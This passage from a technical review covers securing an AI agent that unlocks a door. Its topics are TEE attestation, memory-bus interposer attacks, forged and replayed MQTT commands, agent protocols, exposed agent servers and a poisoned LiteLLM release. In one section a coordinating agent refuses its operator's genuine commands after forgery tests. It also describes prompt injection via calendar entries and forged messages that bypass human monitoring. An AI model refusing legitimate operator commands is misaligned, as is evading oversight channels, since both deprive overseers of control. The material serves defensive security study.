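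*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses the same checks in a system that lets a language model read someone's private records and issue a certificate about them. The prototype runs in Google's cloud, where Google signs a statement containing the TEE's measurements. Anyone who relies on that statement has to trust Google as well as Intel.

### What a valid report leaves open

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* stresses that attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is good. If the agent is vulnerable to instructions hidden in calendar entries and tends to follow them, the phone will still receive a valid report.

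The measurement is also just a long number, which doesn't show what the program does. To find out, someone has to review the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same program.

Data stored outside the TEE needs separate protection. An agent might encrypt its task list and save it on the server's disk. The operator couldn't read the list but could replace it with yesterday's version. The agent needs some way to recognise an old copy, such as a counter that the operator can't turn back.

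TEEs have software flaws too. Breckenridge and colleagues cite attacks that forged attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP, and others that inferred secrets from counts of the instructions a program had run. Another attack gave a malicious hypervisor read and write access to TDX machines. The researchers say verifiers should reject outdated platforms and those with risky features enabled, such as live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server.

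They also argue that software attacks on confidentiality need sustained access or precise timing, and that their system holds private data only briefly. The courier agent keeps its credentials until three o'clock, which would give an attacker much more time.

### Separate protection for the agent, model and applications

Several companies may supply the software on one device, and they may not trust each other. AgenTEE, built by Abdollahi and colleagues, uses Arm's CCA to run the agent, the model and each outside application in separate confidential virtual machines.

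Each virtual machine starts from a public image that contains no secrets. It then connects to the company that owns the component and sends an attestation. The company checks the attestation, then sends the confidential parts, such as the model's weights or the agent's instructions. The virtual machines also attest to one another before they exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system can't read.

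This design reduces the amount of software everyone has to trust. The hypervisor, at about 300,000 lines of code, still assigns memory and processor time, but it can't read the contents of the protected machines. A program of about 27,000 lines enforces the separation.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models, and took the median of nine queries for each combination. AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the total response time compared with ordinary programs on the same device. Responses took between 98 and 485 seconds because the test device was an inexpensive single-board computer with a prototype of CCA and no graphics acceleration. The researchers expect modern phones to be much faster.

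They used a prototype because they found no commercial hardware with CCA when they published in April 2026. Sakurai reported the same in September and used an emulator. The 5.15% figure is therefore an estimate of how real CCA devices might perform.

AgenTEE also assumes that users trust their own device, including the ordinary operating system that passes their requests to the agent. This is reasonable for a phone. On a rented edge server, the unprotected program that receives the request could read it, or change "three" to "two" before it reached the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues leave that case out of scope. To protect the courier request, the phone's encrypted connection would have to end inside the TEE.

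### A relay that can't read its traffic

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies this idea to relays, some of which insert commands into tool calls. In its system, AEGIS, the agent's encrypted connection ends in a small part of the relay that runs inside a TEE. The rest of the relay, including account checks and billing, runs as ordinary software on the host.

The two parts exchange only 18 fields, and none of them can contain the text of a request or a network address. The addresses of the approved providers are part of the measured software, so the operator can't send requests elsewhere without changing the measurement.

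A program on the agent's side sends the request only after successfully checking the attestation. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, earlier relays of this kind let clients check the attestation only after sending the request, when a dishonest relay could already have read it.

The part of AEGIS that handles readable text has 851 lines of code, few enough for one person to review. In a pilot test, two coding agents searched for ten planted violations of the relay's security rules; one found eight and the other found all ten. In other tests, AEGIS blocked four attacks that succeeded against an ordinary relay: altering commands, swapping software packages, tampering only after a trigger, and stealing credentials.

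AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request, or about 18 milliseconds for the courier task's three model calls. Unlike signed responses, it doesn't require the model provider to change anything.

The relay's operator still learns the length and timing of each request and reply, the number of tokens, and which provider handled them. It receives exact token counts for billing, whereas an eavesdropper has to estimate some of this information from encrypted packets. AEGIS adds no padding to hide these patterns. The operator can also drop requests, and the provider still receives the full text.

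### The cost on graphics processors

A TEE in the main processor doesn't cover the graphics processor (GPU), where most large models run. NVIDIA added its own GPU protection with the H100. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explain that this protection works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on secret keys and encrypt the data sent between them. The GPU also signs its own attestation, using keys based on a secret that NVIDIA builds into the chip.

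The GPU needs readable data in its own memory to calculate. That memory is in the same package as the chip, so it is hard to reach without damaging the hardware. However, anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can also defeat the GPU's protection.

Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the system from patents, intercepted messages and partly open drivers, because most of its software is closed. Customers therefore have to rely largely on NVIDIA's own account of how it works.

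*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance overhead of protection by running each test with it on and off, on a server with eight newer B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Speed lost with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs, long replies | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
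| One GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Part of the cost comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Protection raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, so

added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In each step, the model produces one token for every request it is handling. One common program, vLLM, needed about 185 commands per step, which gives an estimated added delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling many commands into one removes most of this delay.

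The headline slowdown of 1% to 3% may be too low for agents that use several GPUs. An agent often sends a long prompt and receives a short tool call, a pattern that had one of the largest slowdowns in the tests. With eight GPUs, the slowdown was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens but only a few percent for replies of 2,048 tokens. The GPUs have to exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt, and when the reply is short, that delay makes up a larger share of the total time.

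The loss of speed also depends on how the software divides the model among GPUs. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens and replies of 256, one model lost 14.5% of its speed and another, divided differently, lost 1.9%. Using a single GPU avoids traffic between GPUs, so a small edge site might lose very little speed if its operator tunes the software.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is affordable. They did not measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machines, and they did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out.

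### Attesting what a model did

An ordinary attestation identifies the software that started, but not how someone trained the model or which prompt led to a particular answer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, add this information to the signed report. Their software runs in a TEE and hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation. For a single answer, the report includes

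H(q), H(M), H(r)

where q is the prompt, M is the model and r is the response. It also includes a hash of the program that divides text into tokens and, where a GPU does the work, the GPU's own attestation.

For the courier request, this could show that the promised model produced the tool call for three o'clock from a specific prompt. Unlike most other checks for a substituted model, it doesn't require the customer to have the weights, only the model's correct hash from a trusted source. Like those checks, it would miss a false calendar entry.

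PAL\*M can also attest to training, fine-tuning and test results, and can link these reports. A customer could then confirm that a company fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset and used that same model to answer a request.

Training data is harder to attest because it may not fit in protected memory. The software reads records from the server's disk in random order, and the operator could change them at any time. An ordinary hash of the records would depend on the order, so PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the results:

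hash of the dataset = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

The product does not depend on the order of its factors. Each record dᵢ is hashed with its position i, so the result also shows whether the operator returned a different record from the one requested.

On a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, the reported overhead was below 11% for common operations. The overhead was much higher for reading records from disk. Calculating statistics for a large text collection took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. The paper reports this as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original time.

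### Attacks through the memory modules

AgenTEE, AEGIS and PAL\*M all exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but an edge server's owner can open the case. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat the main server TEEs using cheap equipment. Their attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, which carries all data passing between the processor and that module.

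The attacks take advantage of how these TEEs encrypt memory:

c = E(k, a, p)

The ciphertext c depends only on the key k, the memory address a and the data p, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose the agent always stores the door's opening time at the same address. On Monday the door opens at three, and an observer sees the ciphertext 7F. On Tuesday it opens at two, and the observer sees C2. If 7F appears on Wednesday morning, the observer knows, without having broken the encryption, that the door will open at three.

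Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this weakness to steal the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestations. When the processor signs a report, its software looks up values in a table, and pieces of the secret key determine which entries it reads. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software filled the table. They then matched the later reads to those entries and recovered the key from a single signature.

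With the key they stole from a processor that Intel rated as fully trusted and up to date, they could sign reports for software running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language model service in ordinary memory while still passing its checks. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor.

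An attacker could therefore take a key from a machine they own and use it to sign false reports for the server beside the base station, without touching that server. The user's phone would accept the false report and send the user's request, login token and all other data to an unprotected machine.

The other attack, Battering RAM, changes the signals between processor and memory. Sakurai explains that it maps several addresses to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. The encryption also doesn't protect against replay. If an attacker saves ciphertext and later restores it to the same address, the processor decrypts it as if it were current.

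| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Records memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses |
| Type of memory | DDR5, used in current servers | DDR4, used in older servers |
| What it broke | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, a service's NVIDIA checks, and the secrecy of keys on AMD SEV-SNP | Memory protection on Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| Equipment | Under $1,000, including second-hand parts | An interposer costing under €50 |
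| Access | The memory slots and control of the operating system | Limited access to the motherboard |

Earlier work put the cost of watching memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with outdated instruments. WireTap, a related attack on older Intel servers, also cost less than $1,000 and took under 45 minutes, according to the forum article *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

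Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven warns that data centre maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. An edge server's owner would have even easier access, and could also make the operating system changes that TEE.fail requires.

### The manufacturers' replies

The manufacturers acknowledge these attacks but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published these limits in 2021, and it issued no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 to the list of affected products but leaves the policy unchanged.

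AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm gave a similar answer about CCA.

This position is consistent with the technical documents, but it conflicts with the way many customers use TEEs. Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator guards the hardware. Many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. On an edge server, the company that guards the hardware may also be the suspected attacker.

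A TEE still makes the courier request much harder to read for people who can't reach the hardware, such as another customer on the server, a remote intruder with administrator rights, or an employee without access to the building. It gives far weaker protection against an owner willing to spend $1,000 and an afternoon attacking the server.

### Showing who guards the machine

With standard attestation, the phone can learn what software is running, but not where the processor is. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, adds a certificate signed by the organisation that guards the machine. The certificate contains the processor's unique identifier, which the phone compares with the identifier in the manufacturer's attestation.

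Checking the processor's identifier against a list of machines the organisation has approved should catch an attestation report forged with a stolen key. The manufacturer's certificates link the key to the processor it came from, so the identifier won't match any machine on the list. The organisation can also withdraw its approval if it sells a machine or suspects tampering.

In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds for both Intel TDX and SGX. Sakurai compares it with several similar systems:

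- AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies the provider. Other organisations generally can't use it, and it works only on AMD processors.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, but cover only Intel's TEEs.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its measures include inspections in person and radio tags that reveal tampering, and adding a machine requires a majority vote.
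- Data Center Execution Assurance uses a separate security chip or a virtual version of one. Reading its signed statement takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

These endorsements work best when the person running the software can't touch the hardware. If a small company runs an attested relay on a rented machine in Google's data centre, Google could vouch for the machine. The relay's owner couldn't install an interposer, but the user would have to trust Google's physical security.

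The endorsement means much less if an edge server's owner signs for their own machine, because the user then has to trust the party that the TEE was supposed to exclude. A mobile operator could vouch for a tenant's server in a locked building beside a base station, provided the tenant can't enter alone. A server in the back room of a shop may have no independent guard to sign for it.

TEE Anchor also assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines, either on site or before delivery. Sakurai says an organisation can reset some of a machine's identity data when installing it, in case someone tampered with it earlier.

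### Locked cabinets and better encryption

A locked cabinet makes it harder to install an interposer, and a tamper sensor could reveal an attempt. For a TEE, the sensor would ideally erase the server's keys as soon as the cabinet opens, since a warning the next morning would come too late to protect the courier request. The sensor would also have to be outside the host operator's control, because it would do little to constrain an operator who could switch it off or explain every alarm as routine maintenance.

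Better memory encryption would address the cause. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers encrypted memory using a value that changed with every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave this up when it increased the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. One of the models in the AgenTEE tests takes up 773 megabytes and would not have fit within the older limit.

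Intel recommends a different memory setting against attacks like Battering RAM. The setting, available on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, attaches a cryptographic check to data in memory, which helps the processor detect when someone has redirected an address. Intel doesn't present this as a defence against TEE.fail, which only records memory traffic.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update. They expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, so a company that installs one of these servers at an edge site today will probably be vulnerable for as long as it keeps the machine.

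Putting the memory inside the processor's package would leave no slot for an interposer. NVIDIA's protected GPUs already have in-package memory, but they still depend on a confidential virtual machine whose data passes through ordinary memory modules.

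## Forged and replayed messages between agents and devices

Protected hardware can keep an agent's software and credentials private on the edge server, but the agent still has to send its command to the lock. In the courier example, the command goes through the message broker on the home hub. Unless the broker is configured to check who sent each command, anyone who can connect to it may be able to open the door without attacking the model, the relay or the edge server.

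### How MQTT carries a command

The MQTT 5.0 standard, edited by Banks, Briggs and colleagues, describes MQTT as a lightweight publish-and-subscribe protocol. Programs publish messages to the broker's named channels, called topics, instead of addressing each other directly. A thermometer can publish a reading every minute with no information about whether a heating controller, a phone app or nothing will receive it.

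A false sensor reading is soon corrected by the next one, but a false unlock command can let a burglar in before anyone corrects it. Zhan and colleagues point out that agents usually inherit MQTT from the devices they control. In the home they studied, every command, status update and audit record passed through one MQTT broker.

To open the door, the agent connects to the broker and publishes a message on the lock's topic. The broker forwards it to the hub's control program, which subscribes to that topic and operates the lock. In the format that Zhan and colleagues used, the message would look like this:

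| Field | In the courier example | What a forger could write |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Courier agent | Any agent's name |
| Message type | Command | The same |
| Time | 15:00:00 | Any time |
| Correlation ID, which links the command to a task | The courier task's number | A copied or invented number |
| Payload | Unlock the front door | Any command |

The sender fills in every field of an MQTT message. The broker can identify the connection that delivered the message, and the account if it requires a login, but MQTT doesn't pass that information to subscribers, so the control program has to rely on what the sender wrote in the message.

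### Four forgeries that the broker accepted

Zhan and colleagues first audited 100 genuine commands covering five types of action. Each had a sender, a time, a correlation ID, a message type and details of the action. The researchers then connected to the broker as a malicious client and tried four kinds of message.

| Test message | Broker's response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No sender | Accepted | Nobody can trace the command |
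| Another agent's name as sender | Accepted | The wrong agent gets the blame |
| A copy of an earlier command | Accepted | The command runs again |
| A command published directly to a safety-critical topic | Accepted | The command bypasses the agent's own checks |

The complete records for the 100 genuine commands therefore show that the agents followed the format, not that anything enforced it.

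These results are unsurprising because an ordinary MQTT broker doesn't inspect message contents. The standard's security chapter, reproduced in Solace's *Security (non-normative)*, lists spoofed messages as a threat, but its advice is not binding. The tests show that this home had no other check on messages. They don't show how many homes have the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues also write that no open-source agent framework enforces the origin of commands, but their evidence covers only the frameworks they used.

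A replay is the easiest forgery because the attacker doesn't have to understand the message. A rogue program subscribed to the lock's topic could save Monday's unlock command and publish it again on Tuesday, when nobody is home.

A command can also be replayed without an attacker. MQTT lets a sender ask the broker to keep the latest message on a topic and deliver it to every new subscriber. If an agent used this option for an unlock command, the control program could receive the command again after restarting and reopen the door.

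### Why an encrypted network doesn't stop this

The broker in these tests was reachable only through Tailscale, a service that joins a user's machines into a private encrypted network. Tailscale keeps strangers out and stops people on the link from reading or changing messages. It can also identify the machine that sent a packet, but it doesn't compare that machine with the agent's name inside the message.

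A malicious add-on on the user's phone can send messages through the same encrypted tunnel as the phone's real agent, because the phone belongs to the private network. The add-on can write "courier agent" in the sender field, and the tunnel delivers the false name unchanged. The broker could compare the name with the machine's network address, but that wouldn't expose a malicious program running on the same machine as the agent it imitates.

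oneM2M's *Security*, part of a standard for connected devices, explains that MQTT clients never authenticate each other directly. They rely on the broker to authenticate each client and to control who may publish or subscribe. In the home that Zhan and colleagues tested, any program with the broker's credentials could pose as any agent.

A rogue program could also avoid human supervision by publishing directly to an agent's inbox. This could bypass the channel to which the system copied agents' messages for a person to watch in the Telegram messaging app.

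### When agents' information drifts apart

Genuine messages also led to inconsistent records. The agents had no shared files, so they put full task descriptions in their messages. Each agent then kept and changed its own copy, and the copies diverged within minutes. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its own Telegram session had no record of it.

In the courier example, the user might move the delivery from three o'clock to four. If the phone's agent updates its copy of the delivery time and the edge server's agent doesn't, the door could open an hour early. Signing the messages wouldn't prevent this, because both agents are genuine and neither has falsified a message.

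Zhan and colleagues addressed this with a shared repository in Git, a tool for tracking changes to files. An additional agent records events there but has no credentials for any device. Each change includes an agent's name and the version that agent started from, so the system can detect when an agent is using an old copy. The paper doesn't measure how well this worked.

The repository can still contain false information. The recording agent gets its events from copied MQTT traffic, so it could record a forged command under the wrong name or miss one that bypassed the copying.

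*EdgeCitadel* (2026) replaces a plain MQTT relay with the NATS messaging system and keeps an adapter for simple MQTT devices. NATS can store streams of messages, which lets agents catch up on what they missed and gives investigators a record to follow, but storing a message doesn't prove who sent it.

### An agent that refused its operator

After the forgery tests, the coordinating agent began to treat all MQTT messages as potentially hostile. It refused genuine MQTT commands from its operator, who had to confirm them through Telegram. An attacker could exploit this by publishing obvious forgeries until the agent stopped obeying any commands sent over MQTT.

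This looks like a model failure by the correct-output test, because the agent would have carried out the operator's command if the model had returned the required tool call. Zhan and colleagues also consider the problem specific to agents built on language models, since a conventional program wouldn't distrust a channel because of what its messages contained.

But the model could not reliably tell the operator's messages from the forgeries, because the infrastructure gave it no evidence of who had sent each one. Refusing every message meant refusing the operator, while obeying every message would have meant obeying the forgeries. The underlying fault is in the infrastructure, since the model's behavior affected only which of these errors occurred.

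Many conventional login systems block an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger can also lock out the owner of an account. A programmer chose that limit and can change it, but nobody set one for the coordinating agent, and a different model might have reacted sooner, later or not at all. Zhan and colleagues observed this failure in one agent and did not measure how many forged messages it takes to cause it.

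The most direct fix is to have ordinary software reject forged messages before the model reads them. A second trusted channel, in this case Telegram, is still useful for recovery.

### Repairing one message

Zhan and colleagues propose giving each agent signing keys, protecting against replayed messages, and limiting who may publish to each topic. They did not build or test these measures, but engineers have long used similar ones in industrial control systems.

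For the courier request, the agent would have a private key that no other program holds, and the broker would have the matching public key. The agent signs

σ = Sign(k, s ‖ c ‖ t ‖ n)

where k is the private key, s is the sender, c is the command, t is the time, n is a number that the agent never uses again, and ‖ joins the fields together. The command has to name the door. If it said only "unlock", an attacker could copy a signed command for the garden shed to the front door's topic.

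The broker then makes four checks:

1. **Topic permission.** The broker checks which account the client logged in with and whether that account may publish on the front door's topic. This stops a compromised music player from sending commands directly to the lock.
2. **Signature.** The broker looks up the public key for the named sender and verifies the signature. A message with no sender fails because there is no key to look up. One with a false sender fails because the forger doesn't have that agent's private key. Any change to the command also makes the signature invalid.
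3. **Time.** The broker rejects the message if its time differs from the broker's clock by more than, say, 30 seconds. Monday's command fails on Tuesday.
4. **Single-use number.** The broker rejects the message if it has already accepted that number from that sender. This stops a copy sent five seconds after the original.

If the message passes, the broker stores the number and forwards the command. It should verify the signature before storing the number, because otherwise an attacker could fill the list with junk numbers or use up a predictable number before the genuine command arrives.

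The time limit keeps the list short. A sender's clock could be 30 seconds fast, so the broker has to store each number for up to 60 seconds. At ten messages per second and 16 bytes per number, the list takes up about 9.6 kilobytes. If the broker loses the list in a restart, it can refuse all commands for the first minute. The agent's clock also has to be accurate, or the broker will reject genuine commands.

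Many brokers already support separate logins and topic permissions, so setting these up may need only configuration. A 2023 internet specification published by the RFC Editor defines one way for a broker to authenticate clients and authorise their actions over TLS. Checking a signature inside each message usually requires extra software.

Zhan and colleagues also mention HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and check a message's authentication code. With HMAC, the broker could forge commands from any agent whose secret it holds. If all the agents shared one secret, any of them could impersonate the others.

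A lock that relies on the broker to check public-key signatures will accept forged commands from a compromised broker. The control program could verify the signatures again, but here it runs on the same hub as the broker, so an intruder who controlled the hub could disable both checks. A lock with enough computing power to verify signatures itself would be safer.

### What a stolen key still permits

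Someone who copies the courier agent's private key and its broker login can sign a new command with the current time and an unused number. The command will pass all four checks, and the log will record the courier agent as the sender.

Topic permissions limit the thief to the doors the agent can open. If the hub also enforces hours the user approved, the thief can open the front door only during those hours. Once the user discovers the theft, they can remove the agent's public key from the broker.

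A security chip can make an agent's signing key hard to copy, but malicious software on the same machine might still use the chip to sign messages. If the agent runs on an edge server without protected memory, the host operator can read the key. An attacker might also register a new key under the agent's name. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) similarly warns that a compromised web certificate authority can let an attacker pose as a trusted agent.

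A signature also can't show that the user wanted the command. If a prompt injection misleads the model, the agent will sign the wrong command with its genuine key.

### What the agent protocols require

Two widely used protocols could carry the request before it reaches MQTT. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different developers give each other tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Neither requires a sender to sign each message.

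| Protection | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the client | Required for every request | Optional; over HTTP, a client that uses it sends an access token with every request |
| Signature on each message | Not required | Not required |
| Detection of repeated messages | Optional | No requirement in the authorisation rules |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also requires encryption in production and permission checks on every operation. These rules would stop an outsider with no credentials, which the broker in the tests did not do. But using message IDs to detect duplicates is optional. Even if an agent checked IDs, an attacker with a stolen access token could give an old command a new ID unless messages were signed.

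A2A lets agents sign their Agent Cards, the files that describe what an agent does and where to reach it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. A signature lets the client detect changes to a card, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The signature doesn't cover the messages that follow.

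A2A's status notifications may legitimately arrive more than once, so Ghumare advises developers to make repeated notifications harmless. This is easy for a status update such as "task complete". A repeated command to unlock a door has no effect while the door is still unlocked, but it could let someone in after the user has locked it again.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) strengthened its authorisation rules, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), but authorisation is still optional under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A tool server that uses it over HTTP must check that each access token was issued for that server, which stops an attacker from using a token stolen from one tool on another. However, anyone who holds one of these bearer tokens can use it on the server it was issued for. A malicious relay could also alter a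 request and forward it with the valid token. Ferrag and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens, timestamps and unique message IDs against theft and replay.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding signed messages and replay protection to MCP without changing the core protocol. The August version is a draft from one company and has not been adopted as a standard. *AI-Auth* (IETF, 2026), also a draft, examines how existing standards could authenticate agents and where gaps remain.

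Even if A2A and MCP adopted signatures, the command that reaches the lock could still be unprotected. When the hub translates a signed request into an MQTT command, it creates a new message that the original signature doesn't cover. The hub would have to sign that message too, or the broker would have to allow only the hub to publish to the lock's topic.

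## Exposed services, stolen credentials and compromised software

An outsider who takes over the edge node can use every credential stored there, including the key that signs the agent's commands, without having to mislead the model. In cases from 2025 and 2026, the way in was a service open to the internet, a credential that worked on other people's devices, an update containing malicious code, or a gateway with a known flaw.

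### Services open to the internet

Ollama is a free program that runs language models on a person's own hardware and answers requests from other programs. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* explains that it normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds an open server can run models at the owner's expense. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stranger may also be able to copy or delete the models.

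OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is more dangerous to leave exposed than a model alone because it also has tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes people using such agents to control smart homes and trade shares. If the courier agent ran on an exposed gateway with no login, a stranger could ask it to unlock the door.

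Counts of these machines vary widely. Hou and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected machines and found 155,423 Ollama servers in April 2025. Across 15 programs they counted 320,102, but that includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers also use for many things other than language models. SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 36% of them appeared only once, while some 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings. Home internet addresses change, so the figure of 175,108 may count some machines more than once.

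Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 open OpenClaw instances on 31 January 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. Because their dates and methods differ, these figures do not reliably measure growth.

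Counts of exposed services don't show how many were broken into. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, researchers sent two questions to 10,600 Ollama servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. SecurityScorecard linked 549 OpenClaw instances to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that OpenClaw was the way in. However, a decoy server described by the SANS Internet Storm Center received 52 requests searching for OpenClaw and other AI services between 10 March and 13 April 2026.

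SentinelOne rates tool calling as the most severe risk when a server is open to the internet and poorly protected, because tools can carry out privileged operations. About 48% of the Ollama hosts advertised tool calling. But a separate agent has to execute the calls, and the advertisement doesn't show whether a host had such an agent or what the agent could control.

Exposed model servers are usually simple to secure. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, a 2026 measurement study of routers and gateways, advises operators to restrict model servers to local connections and to put remote access behind a login or a private network. The study confirmed only one open Ollama server on those devices, which rarely host models.

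### A credential that opened other people's homes

In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. But DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could watch live video, turn on microphones and obtain floor plans of strangers' homes.

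The Romo's messages also pass through an MQTT broker, although the Romo is not a language-model agent. DroneXL (2026) reports that the broker checked each client's login but had no access rules for individual topics. Any logged-in client could subscribe to a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics at once, and read other devices' messages. Encryption did not prevent this, because Azdoufal's program was a legitimate endpoint of an encrypted connection. The data's location did not prevent it either. TechSpot notes that DJI stored the data on servers in the United States, and Azdoufal reached it from Spain.

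According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the fault in late January during an internal review, and two outside researchers then reported it. DJI says it fixed the fault without any action by users and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. It attributed most of the activity to researchers' tests. The statement confirms that the fault also affected some DJI power stations, but gives no number of devices. DroneXL dates the fixes to 8 and 10 February. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI patched a separate flaw involving the vacuum's security PIN by late February and paid one researcher $30,000.

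The Romo already had two security certifications from 2025, which DJI lists in *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*. One covers matters such as default passwords and secure updates, but a vacuum can meet those requirements and still depend on a server that mixes up customers' permissions.

Other manufacturers have had similar faults. In November 2026 a researcher disclosed that any account with Dreame, another maker of robot vacuums, could fetch another account's camera credentials (Schock, 2026, *Dreamehome*). The researcher says Dreame has fixed its servers, but Schock found no notice from the company. In July, *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) described a cloud flaw that affected millions of devices and could expose cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

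### A poisoned update

An attacker who can change a popular program doesn't have to search for exposed machines, because machines that install or update the program download the malicious code. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source router, on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the maintainers used while preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy, obtained a publishing credential and uploaded the two versions outside LiteLLM's normal release process. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. On a router, those secrets could include the keys to every model provider it uses.

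LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because people normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or only 60,000 to 79,000 times in 40 minutes. The number of affected machines is unknown because one machine can download a package many times, and automated systems often do.

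Trend Micro reports that a bug made the malicious code start endless copies of itself, which crashed machines and drew attention to the attack. Without the bug, the attack might have lasted longer.

The attack did not affect people who had pinned their software, meaning they had told the installer to use one particular version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package for running the router, was safe for this reason. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest version. LiteLLM removed the malicious versions, replaced its maintainers' credentials and published a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system. Anyone who had installed a malicious version also had to replace every secret on the machine, because stolen keys still work after the program is deleted.

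PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI advises maintainers to publish with short-lived tokens, since a thief can use a stolen permanent token much later.

Agents can also pick up malicious code through skills, add-ons that tell an agent how to do a task and can include programs. Pirch and colleagues cite hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills that the scanning service VirusTotal documented in February 2026. They also examined four agents and found that each enforced its file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code could therefore bypass the rules. Operating systems avoid this by enforcing such rules in a separate, more privileged program.

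### A gateway with a known flaw

LiteLLM soon needed another repair, for the flaw CVE-2026-42271. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes a feature for previewing a tool server before saving it. The feature accepted a command from the user and ran it on the machine hosting LiteLLM. It required a valid key but didn't check the key holder's permissions, so even the least privileged user could run any command with LiteLLM's full privileges.

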